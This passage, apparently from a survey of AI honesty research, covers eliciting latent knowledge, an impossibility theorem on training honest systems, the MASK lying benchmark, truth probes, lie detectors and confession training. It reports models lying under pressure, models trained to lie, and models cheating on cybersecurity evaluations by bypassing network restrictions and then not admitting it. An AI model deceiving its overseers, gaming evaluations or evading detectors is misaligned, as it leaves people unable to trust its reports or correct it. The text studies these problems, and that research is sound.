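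$$9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 10 \text{ bar}.$$

The proof holds no matter how capable the AI is or what it does with the pumps, as long as it can't interfere with the relief valve or raise the pressure faster than the model allows.

The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is correct. If a pump suddenly stops and sends a shock wave down the pipe, the pressure might rise by 3 bar in a second and reach 15 bar. The pipe would then burst even though the proof contained no mistake. Only measurements can support the figure of 0.5 bar, as with any other scientific claim.

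A defender can reply that the model only has to be cautious. If the engineers assume that pressure could rise by 3 bar a second, they can set the valve to open at 4 bar, and $4 + 3 + 3$ is still 10. They can also monitor the pressure and switch to a simple backup controller if it changes faster than they assumed. Ordinary engineering relies on safety margins of this kind. Anyone writing a proof must also at least state each assumption, so others can challenge it.

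But caution can limit performance. A water main that must stay below 4 bar may not supply the upper floors of tall buildings, and a competitor who assumes 0.5 bar will offer a better service. A backup helps only if it can act before the damage is done.

Capability also makes errors in the model more dangerous. An ordinary controller might never meet the conditions under which the model is wrong. A very capable one that searches millions of plans for the cheapest way to run the network may find a plan that looks cheap because the model omits something. The verifier would pass that plan, as it would every other plan the controller considers.

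The approach is hardest to apply to an oracle that advises people. Its answers affect the world through the people who read them, so the world model would have to predict how people respond, and no mathematical model of human behaviour comes close to supporting such a proof. The approach is much more promising for answers that are programs or machine designs, where the relevant physics is well understood.

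Progress since 2024 has mostly helped the verifier. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to write and check it in Lean. If formal proofs about software become as quick to produce, developers will find it harder to argue that proof is impractical. The specification has benefited less, since turning "do not harm anyone" into mathematics is at least as difficult as translating a theorem faithfully. Faster proofs also don't establish how fast the pressure in a real pipe can rise.

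## Can training make a system report what it believes?

Few questions about pipes, drugs or banks can be settled by formal proof, and for many of them nobody will ever observe the answer directly. An engineer who asks whether a new pipe coating is slowly poisoning the water may have no test that would detect the poison. But if the system has already worked out that the coating is toxic, she only needs it to report what it believes.

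The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, calls the problem of training a system to report what it believes "eliciting latent knowledge". Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary security system.

### The diamond and the camera

An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery that its owners can't operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate examples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

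Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the camera footage. A plan that keeps thieves out gets a high rating, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a glass copy or shows the camera a false picture.

The predictor has to take tampering into account to predict correctly that a tampered-with camera will still show a diamond. Its internal computations therefore contain the information that people need. Christiano and colleagues add an answerer, an extra part of the network that can use those computations. People train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on its stand?"

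More cameras would help for a while. But a capable enough AI that chooses plans by how their footage looks might find a plan that fools every camera. The owners would then be adding more and more sensors to guard the diamond against the AI itself.

### Two answerers with the same grades

People can grade the answerer only when they are confident of the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe two answerers that this training might produce. A direct translator reports what the predictor's computations imply about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

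Suppose people train the answerer on 100 examples with sound cameras, and the first faulty camera appears afterwards:

| Example | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | On its stand | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| 61–100 | Stolen | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| 101 | Stolen | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Both answerers get 100 out of 100 in training, and they would still tie after 100,000 examples if every camera worked. Adding example 101 to the training set would penalise the direct translator for its honest answer, because the person who grades it also sees a diamond and would mark "yes" as correct.

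Training might still produce the direct translator. The predictor has already inferred what is going on, so looking up the result may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but don't want to rely on it. They reject a training strategy if anyone can describe a plausible case in which it would produce an answerer that is plainly wrong about something the system knows. They also want a solution that takes only slightly more computing power than training the system without it.

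### Better evidence for the people who grade

If people could detect more of the tampering, they could grade more cases correctly and catch the human simulator's wrong answers. One way to do this is to have one person operate the building and try to fool a second person who watches the footage. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the correct answer, an answerer that simulates the observer is marked wrong.

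However, training could produce an answerer that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would do as well as the direct translator in training but would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands, such as an obscure way for transistors to corrupt the computer's memory.

AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than finding an explanation that people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could need far less computation to train than one that can also explain why each one folds as it does. With a limited computing budget, people would understand less than the predictor had learned, and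 an answerer could simulate the best-informed people that the budget allowed.

A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. People would adopt those changes and then grade the answers. But the picture that predicts best may not contain anything they recognise as a diamond.

### When the system's concepts don't match ours

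A direct translator has to convert the system's concepts into human ones, which can be easy. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while the owners want to know whether the diamond is in the building, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the three places they are in.

Translating a network's internal model into human concepts can also be hard. A model of a gas that tracks every molecule has no variable for temperature. People can calculate temperature from the molecules' average kinetic energy, but physicists had to discover that rule. People would need a similar rule for each of their concepts, and would have to find it inside a network that no one designed by hand.

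Christiano and colleagues worry less about a network that uses different but clear concepts, such as atoms in place of solid objects, than about one that does some of its reasoning in ways people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all. Such a network could still accurately predict what people would say about diamonds, which is all that a human simulator needs. In its announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

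If people had the complete program for a simulation of our universe, the right match between its variables and ordinary objects might seem obvious once they found it. This gives some reason to hope that people could also recognise the right match in a network. But nobody has described how they would do this for an arbitrary network, and a wrong match could also give convincing answers.

### Penalties that favour the direct translator

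If grades can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, developers could penalize some feature of how the simulator works. Training would then favor the direct translator even when both give identical answers.

The obvious approach is to penalise complexity during training. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 10 million numbers to describe and the dictionary takes 1 million. A penalty on complexity then favours the direct translator. But the dictionary might become more complex as the predictor grows, while human reasoning doesn't. If a much larger predictor needs a dictionary of 100 million numbers, the same penalty favours the human simulator. The penalty therefore fails the worst-case standard, because greater capability can reverse its effect.

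A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although the direct translator has an advantage that might last. It can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage each time. This helps only if the training questions are hard enough to make the human simulator's reasoning take a lot of computing time. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone could design such questions.

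The next penalty applies to an answerer that waits for the predicted footage. The predictor must establish whether the diamond is gone before it can finish predicting the footage, so waiting that long is suspicious. The counterexample is a robber who disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is disabled, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can establish whether it is. An answerer that stops as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe finishes sooner than an honest one, so the penalty favors it.

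Developers could also penalise an answerer for working with many different predictors. An answerer that translates one predictor's internal states would produce gibberish when attached to another, while a human simulator can use any predictor that outputs footage. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it was attached to and outputting nonsense if it was the wrong one. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description.

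Finally, people could compare answers across cases. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but a torn screen reveals the tampering in one of them. An answerer that reports tampering only in that case is probably simulating a human. One objection is that training might instead produce an answerer that works out which set of answers would pass all the checks. Working that out may take more computation than answering honestly, though, and Christiano and colleagues say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive.

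None of these strategies works in every case they could think of. Christiano still put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### A weather reporter that nobody can fully check

Nearly five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI that reads reports from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. The reports include temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can grade answers about those. Nobody has measured whether the sun was shining. The AI may be able to infer it from the other measurements, but the developers can't check its answer.

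In a causal influence diagram of this example, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, but no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward. Friedl and colleagues define the main terms as follows:

- An agent is a rule that gives a way of answering for every set of conditions it might face. It is robustly capable if its way of answering earns the highest possible expected reward in each. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable agent that earns reward for being right about the weather will disregard the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.
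- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on things the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data under the conditions available to them, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained one.
- An honest answer gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A truthful one, as before, matches the facts.

If $x$ is everything the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ stands for its own probabilities, the answer $y$ is honest when

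$$\Pr_A(Y=y \mid x) \;\ge\; \Pr_A(Y=\hat y \mid x) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat y.$$

This definition suits systems that assert facts, as chat assistants do, but it loses information. If a system estimates that a bank has a one in five chance of failing, it would honestly answer "no" if the saver asked whether the bank will fail, though she would probably rather have the estimate.

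Despite the word "agent", Friedl and colleagues say that their results also cover systems without goals, including the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. (Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can be safe without a full solution to this problem.)

### When honest answers are also true

Developers can't observe a system's beliefs, so instead of rewarding honesty directly, they can reward true answers and hope the system learns to answer honestly. But an honest answer can still be false, and Friedl and colleagues use the example of football referees to show two ways this happens.

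One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly tell him that a player is offside, he honestly repeats their mistake because he lacks the information to do better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes somebody has bribed them, so he ignores their correct report and honestly makes a wrong call.

If neither problem arises, honesty and truthfulness coincide. The proof has three steps:

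1. Assume that what the agent observes is enough to determine the true answer $y^*$. Someone with a perfect model of the world would then give $y^*$ a probability of 1.
2. Let $\delta$ be a limit on how much expected reward the agent loses, under any conditions, compared with the best possible way of answering. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent with a small $\delta$ has a nearly correct model of the world. Its probability for the truth is at least $1 - C\delta$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment.
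3. Once $C\delta$ is below one-half, the agent considers the truth more probable than all the alternatives together. Its honest answer is then the true one.

For example, if $C$ is 10 and the agent never loses more than 0.04, it gives the truth a probability of at least 60%.

The result holds for almost all environments in a class that excludes those where the answer changes the world it describes. It therefore doesn't cover an oracle whose forecast could start a bank run.

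Rewarding truth also encourages honesty in less capable agents. If a referee earns a point for each correct call, and an infallible video review checks every call after the match, his best policy is to say what he believes, even though he will sometimes be wrong. Proper scoring rules likewise encourage honest forecasts when someone grades them. Eliciting latent knowledge is harder because training has to produce a system that stays honest when nobody can grade its answer.

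### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues call their version of the human simulator an evaluation simulator, because a program could do the grading instead of a person. The simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator believes to be true.

If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Suppose 5 of the 100 training examples contain glass diamonds that the evaluator always takes for real ones. An agent that predicts the evaluator's judgments scores 100 and an honest agent scores 95, so an agent that earns the highest possible reward can't be honest. Random mistakes do less damage. If the evaluator marks 5 examples wrongly and the agent can't predict which ones, the truth is still its best guess about what she will accept.

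The main theorem allows for perfect grading. It makes four assumptions:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator never makes a mistake under the training conditions.
- She does make a mistake under some other conditions.
- The training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents. For all the developers know, it may output any agent that earns the highest possible reward under the training conditions.

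The conclusion is that training may output an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the weather developers borrow a sunshine recorder for 100 days and grade every answer about sunshine correctly. Once they return it, they have to guess from the temperature and rainfall, and on a cold, bright day they guess that it was cloudy. The proof compares two rewards that the trained agent might be pursuing:

1. Let $U$ be 1 if the agent gives the most probable true answer, given what it observes, and 0 otherwise. Let $\tilde U$ be 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise.
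2. While the developers have the recorder, the evaluator is always right. Exactly the same ways of answering are therefore best for $U$ and for $\tilde U$.
3. On the cold, bright day, "sunny" earns 1 under $U$ and 0 under $\tilde U$, while "cloudy" earns 0 under $U$ and 1 under $\tilde U$.
4. An agent that maximises $\tilde U$ under all conditions therefore earns the highest possible reward in training, but answers "cloudy" on that day.
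5. The training strategy may output any agent that earns the highest possible reward in training, so it may output this one.

The argument holds for any number of training examples and however capable the agent is, as long as the evaluator makes at least one mistake outside training.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that developers who rely only on grading a system's answers cannot be certain that training will make it honest, even if every grade is correct. It doesn't show that training is certain, or even likely, to produce a dishonest system, so the word "impossibility" in the title suggests more than the theorem establishes.

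The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. In the formal definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if it may output either, whatever the odds. A strategy that produced an honest agent 999,999 times in a million would still count as indifferent. With this assumption, the last step of the proof follows almost immediately. Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out that the two answerers can get identical grades. The theorem's main contribution is showing that this problem affects a whole class of training strategies and specifying what a developer would have to change to avoid it.

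One option is to look inside the system. The theorem concerns rewards for answers that match the evaluator's judgement, so it doesn't apply to a method that also measures how the system reached its answer. Several proposals try to do this, including probes that read a network's internal activity.

Another option is to find a training method that favours honest agents. Training algorithms find some solutions much more easily than others, and the penalties on complexity and computing time were attempts to exploit this. If developers could prove that their method never outputs an evaluation simulator, the method would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. Even without such a proof, a tendency towards honesty could make an honest result very likely, though not certain.

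To build an oracle that stays safe at any capability, though, developers would also need a reason to think the probability will stay high as systems improve. The counterexample to the complexity penalty shows how it could fall.

Developers could also ask only questions on which the evaluator is never wrong. A proof checker without bugs satisfies this condition, so the theorem is no obstacle to an oracle that only proves formal statements. But this restriction excludes most of the questions people wanted an honest oracle to answer.

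The real problem is harder than the mathematical one in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and understand each question alike. This leaves out the mismatch of concepts that ARC considered the core difficulty. If nothing in a system's model corresponds to "diamond", it isn't clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

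### What ARC has worked on since

ARC has turned to studying how networks compute their outputs. One hope was to detect when a system gets a good result for an unusual reason. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. If a new plan produced the same picture for a different reason, people could reject the plan without translating the system's concepts.

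This approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, has made little progress. An ARC researcher, giving his own views in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the approach is "mostly on the back burner".

Since 2025, ARC's main goal has been to find a more efficient way to estimate how often a network will show a given behavior than testing it on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how this could help with safety. Developers would build a detector for catastrophic outputs, then train the system to make those outputs as rare as possible. To do this, they need to estimate how rare the outputs are, which random testing can't practically do for very rare events.

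Suppose the detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which has a one in a million chance. If the developers can establish from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million random tests. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe directly would take about a billion billion.

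ARC conjectures that, for every type of network, some "mechanistic" method can estimate average behaviour at least as well as random testing in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is never to assume that a network behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs.

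For example, suppose a network takes one of 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, and the available explanation suggests an average output of 0. Developers try 100 inputs and get an output of 1 each time. Random testing would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would count only the 100 known cases and give an estimate of about 0.0001 until there was a structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere. This caution makes sense for a system that may have learned to behave well whenever people test it, though it would be a poor way to predict the weather.

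The explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would read it. Nobody would have to express everything the network does in human concepts. But people would still have to specify what counts as a catastrophe, and ARC acknowledges that a system smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. For instance, if the detector judged the vault by its camera footage, even an exact estimate of how often it raised the alarm would leave out thefts that the footage didn't show. ARC believes its research can eventually deal with this problem too.

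The clearest result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, whose weights are still random. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without using any particular input. For wide networks, this was substantially more efficient than running the network on random inputs, both in theory and in experiments.

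An untrained network has no beliefs to report, so this is still a long way from an honest oracle. ARC said in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its methods must handle trained networks to be of practical use, and that it is working on this. It had reported some progress in 2025 on trained networks with only two layers. It has also launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks.

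Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into them, and the method needs an explanation of that structure. The ARC researcher says that his colleagues don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He and his colleagues also expect to have to build up the explanation during training. Most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting it reveals only what it outputs for each input. If a network could end up scrambled in this way, examining it after training would be too late.

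Christiano has since come back to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and says advancing it will be his main focus for the next six months.

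## Can a false answer be detected from the system's internals or its own reports?

The theorem about graded answers doesn't rule out other ways of detecting lies. Developers can examine the computations behind an answer, or ask the system afterwards whether it was honest. To test either method, they need answers they know to be lies rather than honest mistakes.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

To show that a model is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes, give it a reason to say something else, and compare the two. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 1,500 examples. One concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

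1. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief.
2. They give the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal.
3. A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

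A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. For example, a model that believes a rate was 11.4% but writes 4% under pressure has lied.

Ten prominent models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues think honesty depends more on how developers design and fine-tune a model than on its capability. If so, developers can't expect honesty to improve by itself as models learn more.

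Simple remedies made the models somewhat more honest but did not stop them from lying. A summary of the same work, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, reports that telling models to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and that altering their internal activations improved it by about 14% in some cases.

Newer models score much better, but it is hard to tell how much more honest they are. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, lists honesty scores from about 42 to 96 out of 100. The score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so a model loses no points for being evasive or having no clear belief. These cases make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A model that scored 70 with 30% of its responses in this group would have stated its belief only 40% of the time.

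*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Anthropic, gives MASK scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the dishonesty rate on a modified version of MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives rates of only 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but by then the company had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. That seems reasonable, since a model that writes lines for a dishonest character isn't trying to deceive its user. But these figures don't show how much of the drop came from greater honesty and how much from more lenient grading.

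MASK also misses some kinds of dishonesty. It counts only explicit falsehoods, so it would pass a misleading reply, such as telling the saver that her bank had never failed to repay a depositor. More seriously, it treats whatever the model says without pressure as the model's belief, so it can detect a lie told only under pressure but not a falsehood the model always tells. A human simulator would tell people what they already think in both conditions, so MASK would never catch it.

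### Does a model have beliefs to misreport?

All this assumes that a model has fairly stable beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this by checking whether a single number could predict many of a model's answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to decide whether to test patients for kidney disease, work out who was the werewolf in a party game, and predict the results of social science experiments. For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions, of which one asked for a numerical probability, two for a rough rating of how likely something was, and thirteen for a decision.

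They then used some of the answers to infer a degree of belief, $z$, between 0 and 1, and used $z$ to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the prediction was

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} \;=\; \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

This means a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, though by how much depends on the question. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

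The stated probability alone was almost as informative as all the other answers together. In the best models, it had over 90% of the predictive power of the full inferred belief, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if the full belief ranked 90% of cases correctly, the stated probability would rank at least 86% correctly. In weak models, it summarized the full belief much less well.

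The strongest models were also more consistent when the same choice was worded differently. Suppose a model should act if it assigns an event a probability of at least 33%. Smolin and Wilder could state that threshold directly, say that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet at two to one. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the choice was worded as a bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

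This is encouraging for anyone who wants an oracle that gives probabilities, because more capable models' stated probabilities seem to be a better guide to their behaviour. But nobody gave these models a reason to lie, and Smolin and Wilder inferred their beliefs entirely from their outputs. A model that based its answers to all 16 questions on the same falsehood would appear to believe it.

A model's beliefs also change as it reasons. In two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model had begun. MASK measures a model's belief in one conversation and puts the model under pressure in another, so an apparent lie could sometimes be a change in belief. Asking the question several times without pressure reduces this problem but may not remove it.

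### What a probe measures

To catch a model that always tells the same false story, researchers have to look inside it. As a neural network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. If $h$ is the list of activations, a typical probe gives the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

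Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by training the probe on statements labelled true or false. They keep the probe simple so that it can't compute much itself. If it can still separate true statements from false ones, the network has probably already computed something related to truth.

But people can label only statements whose truth they know. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues showed that a probe could recover information about truth without any labels. Their method uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training reduces the penalty

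$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. For "this main is lead" and "this main is not lead", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of only 0.01. The penalty rises to 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5, and to 1.13 if they are 0.9 and 0.8.

But other things besides the truth also behave this way. If most people think the main is lead, they also think the negation is false, so a probe that measured popular opinion could have as low a penalty as one that measured the system's own belief.

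Labeling only easy statements doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a network's activations include two useful numbers. The first is $+1$ if the system considers a statement true and $-1$ if it doesn't. The second is $+2$ if most people would consider the statement true and $-2$ if they wouldn't, because the network represents popular opinion more strongly. On easy statements the two numbers always have the same sign, and ordinary training would give the second twice as much weight.

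Now take a true statement that the system believes but most people would reject. The probe's score is proportional to

$$1\times 1 + 2\times(-2) = -3,$$

so it labels the statement false. A probe may also pick up something much cruder, such as wording that happens to be more common in true statements.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weeding out such features by nudging the activations in a chosen direction and keeping that direction only if the correct answer becomes more probable. This could eliminate features that the network contains but doesn't use. However, the test requires knowing the correct answer, so people can't run it on the questions for which they would most like to use a probe.

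### Detecting lies in models trained to lie

Researchers can create harder tests by training models to answer falsely. In 2025, Anthropic compared honesty and lie-detection techniques on such models. Fairly simple techniques, such as further training on general examples of honesty, did well, but none was fully reliable.

Testing a lie detector on a model trained to give false answers works only if the model still believes the truth. Training a model to say that Lyon is the capital of France might teach it to hide what it knows, but it might also change what it believes. In the second case, a detector that classed the answer as sincere would be right, but the researchers would wrongly count this as a missed lie.

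Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that earlier models trained to lie often failed this requirement, so both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors are hard to interpret. They built 13 new models and checked each one's hidden beliefs in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They also confirmed that these beliefs showed up in tasks outside the training set.

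Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. Two were probes, including a new one built around a follow-up question. The third used the probabilities that the model assigned to words, and the fourth was another model that read the chain of thought. When the researchers simply prompted ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. They tested 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

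On the models trained to lie, the probes and the word-probability detector all did much worse, though the new probe held up best. Only the chain-of-thought reader still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears). Cooney and colleagues say this is partly because they chose models whose hidden beliefs were readable in the chain of thought.

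Even 0.82 would leave operators with many false alarms. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them lies, and the detector correctly classifies 82% of the lies and 82% of the honest answers. It catches 82 lies but also flags 1,782 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 23 is real. That might still help operators decide which answers to investigate, but it would not be enough to certify a system as honest. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

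The contrast between the two tests matters more than the exact scores. A model that is instructed to lie may represent the lie much as it represents people's deliberate falsehoods in its training text. But training can produce false answers in other ways, and a detector built on prompted lies may miss them. The improvement with capability is therefore encouraging for detecting prompted lies, but it is much weaker evidence that detectors will catch false answers produced by training.

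### Rewarding a separate confession

Asking a model whether it behaved honestly takes less work than examining its internals, but models don't reliably admit dishonesty. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online or trying to bypass network restrictions. When asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

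Reading the models' chains of thought didn't solve the problem, because some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step in question. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a person who relied on the models' own reports would have missed most of the cheating.

Training discourages a model from admitting a fault if the admission lowers its reward. In 2025, OpenAI introduced "confessions" to try to remove this disincentive. The model answers as usual, then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Graders reward this account only for honesty, and its contents do not affect the reward for the original answer.

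Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and earns 1 point for the program. An honest confession earns another point, while a false one earns a point only if the grader doesn't catch it. Let $q$ be the chance that the grader does. The expected totals are:

| Scheme | Confess | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the cheating loses the point for the program | $1$ | $2-q$ |
| The two rewards are separate | $2$ | $2-q$ |

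The first scheme rewards concealment unless the grader catches every false confession. The second rewards honesty as long as the grader catches some of them, which is an advantage because developers rarely have perfect graders.

OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5. The model's confessions often reported faults that its main answer had hidden, although training made the confessions only modestly more honest. A confession also can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't detected, such as mistaking a toxic pipe coating for a safe one.

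The harder case is when the model knows the coating is toxic but no grader could find out. Then $q$ is zero, and confessing and concealing receive the same reward, so the scheme no longer gives the model a reason to be honest. Training might still favour the truth if it is easier to report than to cover up. If the grader is predictably wrong about coatings, the scheme even rewards a false confession that matches her mistake. Separating the rewards therefore removes one reason to lie but still requires someone who can recognise an honest account.

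### Telling the model how it will be graded

If developers can't provide perfect grading, they might still tell the model how good each evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. Users later give the model a description of a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model has learned how answers vary with the quality of grading and will extend that pattern to the better evaluator.

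In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. A number $s$, between 0.5 and 1.5, set the model's reward for agreeing with a wrong sum, while correcting the user always earned 1. The model also received a label indicating how suggestible the evaluator was.

Without the label, the model has no good basis for choosing when to agree. If $s$ averages 1, agreeing with wrong sums and correcting them get the same reward on average. Agreeing with correct sums is always rewarded, so a model can do as well as possible by agreeing with everything. With the label, it can do better by correcting wrong sums when $s$ is below 1 and agreeing with them when $s$ is above 1. After training, Harris and colleagues gave the model a label describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

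The model agreed with wrong sums 47.9% of the time with ordinary training and 21.6% of the time with accurate labels. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Labels assigned at random made no real difference, so the improvement didn't come just from adding words to the prompt.

But these averages combine very different results. Harris and colleagues trained nine models with accurate labels, changing only the random starting point. Six learned to follow the labels, while three went on agreeing with wrong sums. Anyone can spot the three failures by checking the arithmetic. If the question were whether a coating will slowly poison people, the nine models would disagree and developers might not know which to believe.

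The experiment is also easier than the problem it is meant to help with. Whenever $s$ was below 1, training included many examples that rewarded the model for correcting the user. An oracle trained only by people who were all wrong about the same thing would have no such examples.

A second experiment comes closer to that situation, because all the training examples were politically biased. Harris and colleagues labelled each response with its slant, then asked the trained model for unbiased responses. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training on the same responses without labels. The original model was even-handed in 82.0% of cases before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. The automated judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

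The right label might still lead a system to report the truth where ordinary grading can't, if the system understands evaluators well enough to imagine one who is never fooled. But it might imagine only a very careful human, which would make it another human simulator. For the method to work, imagining an evaluator who is never fooled would have to lead to different answers than imagining a very careful human, on questions that nobody could grade in training.

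### Testing without an answer key

Researchers could judge each of these methods because they knew the right answers. They could look up the poverty rate, add the numbers or check what they had trained a model to hide. When a system is far more capable than its evaluators, they don't have the right answers to the questions where people most need to know whether it is lying.

Developers can get some evidence by creating an artificial gap between the people who label the training data and the people who check the results. They could train a probe using only labels from first-year chemistry students, then test it on questions that professional chemists can answer. If the probe still found what the system believed when the students were wrong, that would be encouraging. They could repeat this with larger gaps and see whether performance declined. But they can't test a gap larger than the one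 between their weakest and best evaluators, so any claim about a system far beyond the best evaluators would be an extrapolation.

The other difficulty arises when developers use a detector during training. If they penalise every answer it flags, the system can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by giving false answers that the detector misses, and training rewards both equally. This applies whether the detector is a probe, a model that reads chains of thought or a person who grades confessions. Companies already use similar penalties. When xAI trained Grok 4.20, for example, a language model judged how bad Grok's behaviour was, and Grok's reward was reduced accordingly. This may well have made Grok more honest, but a low badness score from that judge would be weak evidence that it had.

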